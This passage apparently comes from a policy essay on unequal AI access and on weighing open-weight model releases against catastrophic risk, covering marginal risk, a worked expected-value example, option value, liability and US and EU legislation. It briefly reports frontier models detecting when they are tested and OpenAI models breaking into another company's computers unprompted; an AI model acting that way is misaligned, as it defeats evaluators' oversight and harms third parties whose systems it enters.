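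Microsoft says the gap between North and South is growing, but OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) says countries with low use of ChatGPT are catching up. Both could be right, because the companies measure different things. If use rises from 10% to 13% of people in a poor country and from 25% to 30% in a rich one, use has grown faster in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 15 percentage points to 17.

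Language matters too. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training AI. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, but the most common of those languages include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

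People who wait for the next model may lose more than a small improvement if today's models handle their language badly, because the next one may be the first they find useful. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Japan, South Korea and Thailand to better abilities in Asian languages. A delay could harm speakers of such languages much more than English speakers, but only if the developer has trained the new model on their language.

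Within countries, access also depends on what people can pay. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500 subscription with 25 times the usage allowance of its Plus plan, and a service that runs its best model up to eight times faster for six times the price. On the same day it announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes close to that model's ability for a fifth of the price. Poorer customers therefore get a model that is nearly as good, but they often get it later and can use it less.

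Some other gaps have narrowed. Users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026, up from 42.2% in July 2024, according to Rijo. People aged 65 and over tripled their share but still sent only 2.7%.

Free weights don't remove these barriers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that the best open models for a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, and describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, but this is true only of people with a suitable computer and reliable power. A patient in Nairobi can benefit from AI Consult without having either, but her clinic needs electronic records, an internet connection and a trained officer who will act on the warning. Penda is a private urban network that already audits its care. Agweyu and colleagues think the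 same tool might help more in places with fewer resources, but those places are the least likely to have the records, connection and staff it requires.

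## How access can be weighed against harm

A better medical model would help a clinic in Nairobi a little, but a pandemic started using the model could close it. Anyone deciding whether to release such a model has to compare likely but limited gains with an unlikely but enormous loss. Calculating the expected gains and losses can't settle the question, but it shows which disagreements would change the answer.

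### Marginal risk

Criminals already had search engines, textbooks and older models, so a new model doesn't cause all the harm they do with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose counting only the marginal risk, meaning the risk of misuse that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of their method, which could be applied, for example, to the worry that fraudsters will use an open model to write fake invoices to hospitals.

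1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences work, such as spam filters and a second signature on large payments.
4. Look for evidence of how much the open model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

The steps that assess defences can change the result completely. A model that writes perfect fake invoices adds little danger if the hospital phones every supplier before paying into a new account.

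Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They judged this risk low for finding software flaws, because older tools could already find them and defenders could use the new tools too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

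Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software was reasonable in 2024, but it has dated quickly, because GLM-5.3 can now turn a published Firefox repair into a working attack for about $1,000. They did expect the risk to change as models and defences changed. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm will follow, partly because users will fine-tune the model and partly because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. They want developers to decide beforehand which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

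### When small additions make a large total

Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 5% compared with the models already available. After 20 such releases, the chance would be more than two and a half times what it was at the start.

One remedy is to compare every model with what people could do on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. Another is to cap the total added risk, as some countries cap the total pollution from their factories. Both have a drawback for a developer that arrives late, because withholding a twentieth model removes almost none of the danger if 19 similar ones are already public.

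Marginal risk therefore seems the right measure for one developer making one decision, but not for a government writing a rule for all developers. The government's rule affects all 20 releases, so it should compare a world with them to one without them.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers sometimes argue that holding a model back is pointless because a rival will soon publish one like it. This can be true, as it was for GPT-2.

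The argument that a rival would release a similar model anyway reduces the benefits credited to a release as well as the harm. If a rival is certain to publish an equally good model in six months, publishing today brings six months of extra benefit and danger, and we still need to know which is larger. Those months may also be unusually dangerous, because defenders have had no time to prepare.

The prediction that someone else will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose three developers would each prefer that nobody publish, but each expects one of the others to do it. All three publish, and each says its own release made no difference. A shared rule could prevent this if it covered all three, but that is hard to arrange when one is in another country.

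The argument is strongest for a model that only matches what people can already download, and weakest for one well ahead of its rivals, since nobody else could release an equivalent for months.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights now and keeping them private. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- *B* is the benefit of releasing the model now.
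- *h* is the ordinary harm, such as fraud.
- *L* is the loss in a catastrophe.
- *p* is how much release adds to the probability of a catastrophe from misuse or accident.
- *q* is how much restriction adds to the probability of a lasting tyranny, which for simplicity causes the same loss *L*.

Release is better when

*B* − *h* + (*q* − *p*)*L* > 0.

Suppose *B* is $20 billion, *h* is $2 billion and *L* is $10 trillion. If restriction adds nothing to the risk of tyranny (*q* = 0), release is better as long as *p* is below $18 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.18%. If *q* is 0.5%, the break-even value of *p* rises to 0.68%.

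The table gives the net value of release for several combinations of *p* and *q*.

| | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | +$8 billion | −$32 billion | −$82 billion |
| *q* = 0.5% | +$58 billion | +$18 billion | −$32 billion |
| *q* = 1% | +$108 billion | +$68 billion | +$18 billion |

Changing the ordinary harm has much less effect. If *h* doubles to $4 billion, the break-even value of *p* with *q* at zero falls only from 0.18% to 0.16%. Doubling the benefit raises it to 0.38%. But two people who agree on the benefits and the amount of fraud will reach opposite conclusions if one thinks *p* is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 1%.

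When Altman asks the world to accept "some bad things" but no catastrophes, he is talking about *h* and assuming that *p* is close to zero. Many safety advocates could agree with him about *h* and still oppose a release because they dispute his assumption about *p*.

Nobody can measure *p* well. If it is 0.18% for every release and developers publish 50 models, there is about a 91% chance that no catastrophe follows. If *p* is 1%, more than five times as high, that chance is still about 60%. Fifty releases without a catastrophe therefore hardly help to distinguish an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. Experiments on beginners and simulated networks help somewhat, but they measure steps towards a catastrophe rather than its probability.

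There is even less evidence about *q*. The pseudonymous writer nonplus put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 23%, but *q* is only the part that one restriction adds. If restricting every frontier model raised that figure by a tenth, through 50 separate decisions, each decision would add roughly 0.05 percentage points. *q* must also depend on the type of restriction. A six-month delay that applies to several rival companies probably adds much less than letting one company keep its best model to itself for years.

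The size of the loss matters too. Ten trillion dollars is about a month of the world's economic output, so the example describes something like a severe pandemic. If *L* were a hundred times larger, the benefits and the fraud would barely affect the answer, which would depend on whether *p* was larger than *q*. Naam and Bostrom both argue roughly this way, though they disagree about which is larger.

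Adding up dollars also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people become. The Stanford economist Charles Jones dropped this assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He found that the more quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, the less risk of extinction they should accept for faster growth. He also found that they should accept considerably more risk if AI would lengthen their lives.

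### The value of waiting

In the formula, the developer decides only once, but a developer that keeps the weights private today can still publish them next year. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to irreversible decisions such as building on wild land.

In the invented example, suppose *q* is zero and *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3%. The average value of *p* is 0.15%, just below the break-even value, so publishing now is worth $18 billion minus $15 billion, or $3 billion. But suppose six months of testing would reveal the true value of *p*, at a cost of $4 billion in lost benefits. Half the time the model is safe, and publishing it brings $14 billion. The other half, the developer keeps it private and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $7 billion on average, more than twice as much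 as publishing immediately.

This result depends on what the tests reveal. If they revealed nothing, the developer would lose $4 billion in benefits and still face the same average risk, so publishing at the start would have been better. A delay needs to produce something, such as information or repairs, to justify the lost benefits.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, built a fuller version of this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, businesses in many sectors decide when to adopt a productive new technology that might cause a disaster. If it does, some of them cannot go back to the old technology. Society grows more confident that the new technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement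 is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, businesses adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

They also found that a single rule for every sector is generally not enough. A government might want to allow the technology in film-making before allowing it in power stations. A company that hosts a model can enforce at least some of these distinctions, but a developer can't once it has published the weights.

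In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans questions how society learns in this kind of model. He shows that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption may be better because the harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption can be reversed. The argument gives some theoretical support to iterative deployment, but it supports hosted access much better than open weights, and it doesn't apply to a treacherous turn.

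A developer can prepare for these choices before the commercial pressure begins. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggest a grid with a row for each group of users, from government testers to the general public, and a column for each kind of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. The developer would record in each box whether the evidence is for access, is against it or is unclear, and would commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. They suggest a long, closely monitored trial where the evidence is unclear, and advise special caution about weights.

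### When waiting can't be undone

Waiting has permanent costs of its own, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier release would have helped.

A delay can also close off choices if it applies only to the public. Suppose a company withholds a model for six months but uses it internally, and the model doubles the speed of its research. The company makes a year's progress in that time, so its lead over rivals working at the old speed grows by six months. If this continues, the company may eventually be too far ahead for anyone to check its power, and releasing the original model would no longer help. Anyone who takes *q* seriously should want the delay to cover internal use as well, or at least want outside institutions to have access during it.

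A government that waits for better evidence about *p* can also lose choices. It can still permit a release later, but it may no longer be able to prevent one, because a treaty that would be enforceable now may not be enforceable in five years as training gets cheaper.

### Who accepts the risk

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. A developer and its customers receive much of *B*, while the victims of fraud or a pandemic may never have used the model. Even people who have no means of using AI could catch an engineered disease. They might also benefit from a medicine that AI helped to discover, but nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

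People generally demand much more safety when they have not chosen a risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. His method was too crude for the exact ratio to be taken seriously, but law and ordinary morality also distinguish between chosen and imposed risks. That distinction supports drawing the line roughly where Masley does, at tools that endanger other people.

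Drug approval, road traffic and nuclear power show three ways to turn this distinction into rules.

| Field | Who bears most of the risk | How American regulators decide what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The patient, who can refuse | The maker must show before sale that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Roads | Drivers, passengers and people nearby | Officials compare the cost of a safety measure with the value of the deaths and injuries it prevents |
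| Nuclear power | People who live nearby | The regulator aims to keep the added risk of death very small compared with other risks |

A drug regulator will accept severe side effects if the disease is bad enough. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through a programme that registered doctors, pharmacies and patients and required pregnancy tests. This form of vetted access works because a pharmacy can refuse to hand over the pills and nobody can copy them for free.

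The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a road barrier expected to save one life is worth building at $5 million but not at $50 million. About 40,000 people still die on American roads each year. Altman wants society to treat fraud and other ordinary harm much as the department treats road risk. This method suits harms that happen often enough to be counted.

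In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes. A related target is less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in around 20,000 years of combined operation, or about one every 4,000 years. The American target doesn't apply to the Soviet and Japanese plants in this count, but the record is a reason not to trust calculated probabilities too much.

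The nuclear approach best suits AI help with pathogens, since one failure can harm many people who never agreed to the risk. But nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A regulator can also shut down a reactor that turns out to be unsafe.

### Making those who release pay

Governments can also let a company decide whether to release a model and make it pay for any harm. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage to other people, a company that must pay for all of it faces an expected cost of $10 million. Unless the company expects to gain more than that, it will withhold the model or spend money on making it safer. The government doesn't need to know the probability, as long as the company has a reason to find out.

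This works much better for *h* than for *L*. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $10 trillion in damage, because it would go bankrupt after paying half a percent of it. If the chance of that catastrophe is 0.5%, the expected loss to society is $50 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $250 million.

Insurance helps with part of this problem. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless customers more and may insist on inspections. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above that limit, which can be large. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost well over $100 billion. Insurers would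 also struggle to price cover for an AI catastrophe, since they don't know *p* either.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that neither approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best result in their model. Combining testing with liability comes close if tests are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the damage. This combination seems sensible for hosted models.

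Liability is harder to apply to open weights. The developer earns nothing directly from most copies, can't see how people use them, and may be outside the jurisdiction of the victim's courts. Someone else may have removed the safeguards before the harm occurred. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), there is no precedent on whether publishing a frontier model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence.

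Strict liability could also discourage releases that do more good than harm. A university that publishes a useful model could be sued for the damage its users cause, even though it gets none of the money they earn. Liability also covers only the harm done by releasing a model, since nobody will be able to sue the regulator if a restriction helps to bring about a tyranny.

### Three American proposals

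By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main condition for release | Who tests the models |
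|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve the model first | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | Government staff inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act comes closest to drug approval, because a developer would have to wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Approval before release is particularly useful for open weights, because an order to halt after release would come too late. The drawbacks are that the public loses benefits while officials decide, and that officials gain power over which models the public may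 have. That power could add to *q* if a government used it to favour its friends.

The draft SAFE AI Act deals most directly with people who never agreed to the risk, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's computers on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July, the developer would have to pay. The wording seems to fit this kind of accident better than a break-in that a criminal tells the model to carry out. The government would also test models before companies use them internally and before release.

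The draft would also let regulators limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that the Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, they could match today's best closed models in a third of that time.

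Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on developers disclosing information than on their getting permission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls the July version a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached". Any developer that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, and the government would have an emergency power. This approach causes little delay for the public and gives officials less control over ordinary releases. It works well if *p* is usually small and officials can recognise the exceptions in time.

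Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act left decisions about seriously threatening models to their developers. The revised act doesn't meet the minimum demand that ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made in a September letter to the Senate, which was that the government rather than the companies set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026).

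The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This gives "catastrophe" a numerical threshold, which Altman has not done, but $1 billion is only one ten-thousandth of the $10 trillion loss in the invented example. A regulator must still decide how likely the harm has to be for the risk to count as "material". Almost any strong model has some chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage, so depending on that decision, the definition could cover nearly all strong models or very few.

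Anthropic has used similar figures in its draft law. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Laws that define a catastrophe in the same way can still differ greatly in how much the government has to prove before it can act.

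### Open models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers must give regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the rule of six calculations per weight per token, a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token would pass this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. They don't need prior approval, so the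 Act falls between the MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to spare small projects, but the amount of computing is an imperfect sign of danger. A smaller, well-trained model can be better at hacking than a larger one, and the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which helps if officials notice the model early enough.

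The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that proves too dangerous. If the model's weights are open, however, this can't remove the copies people already have.
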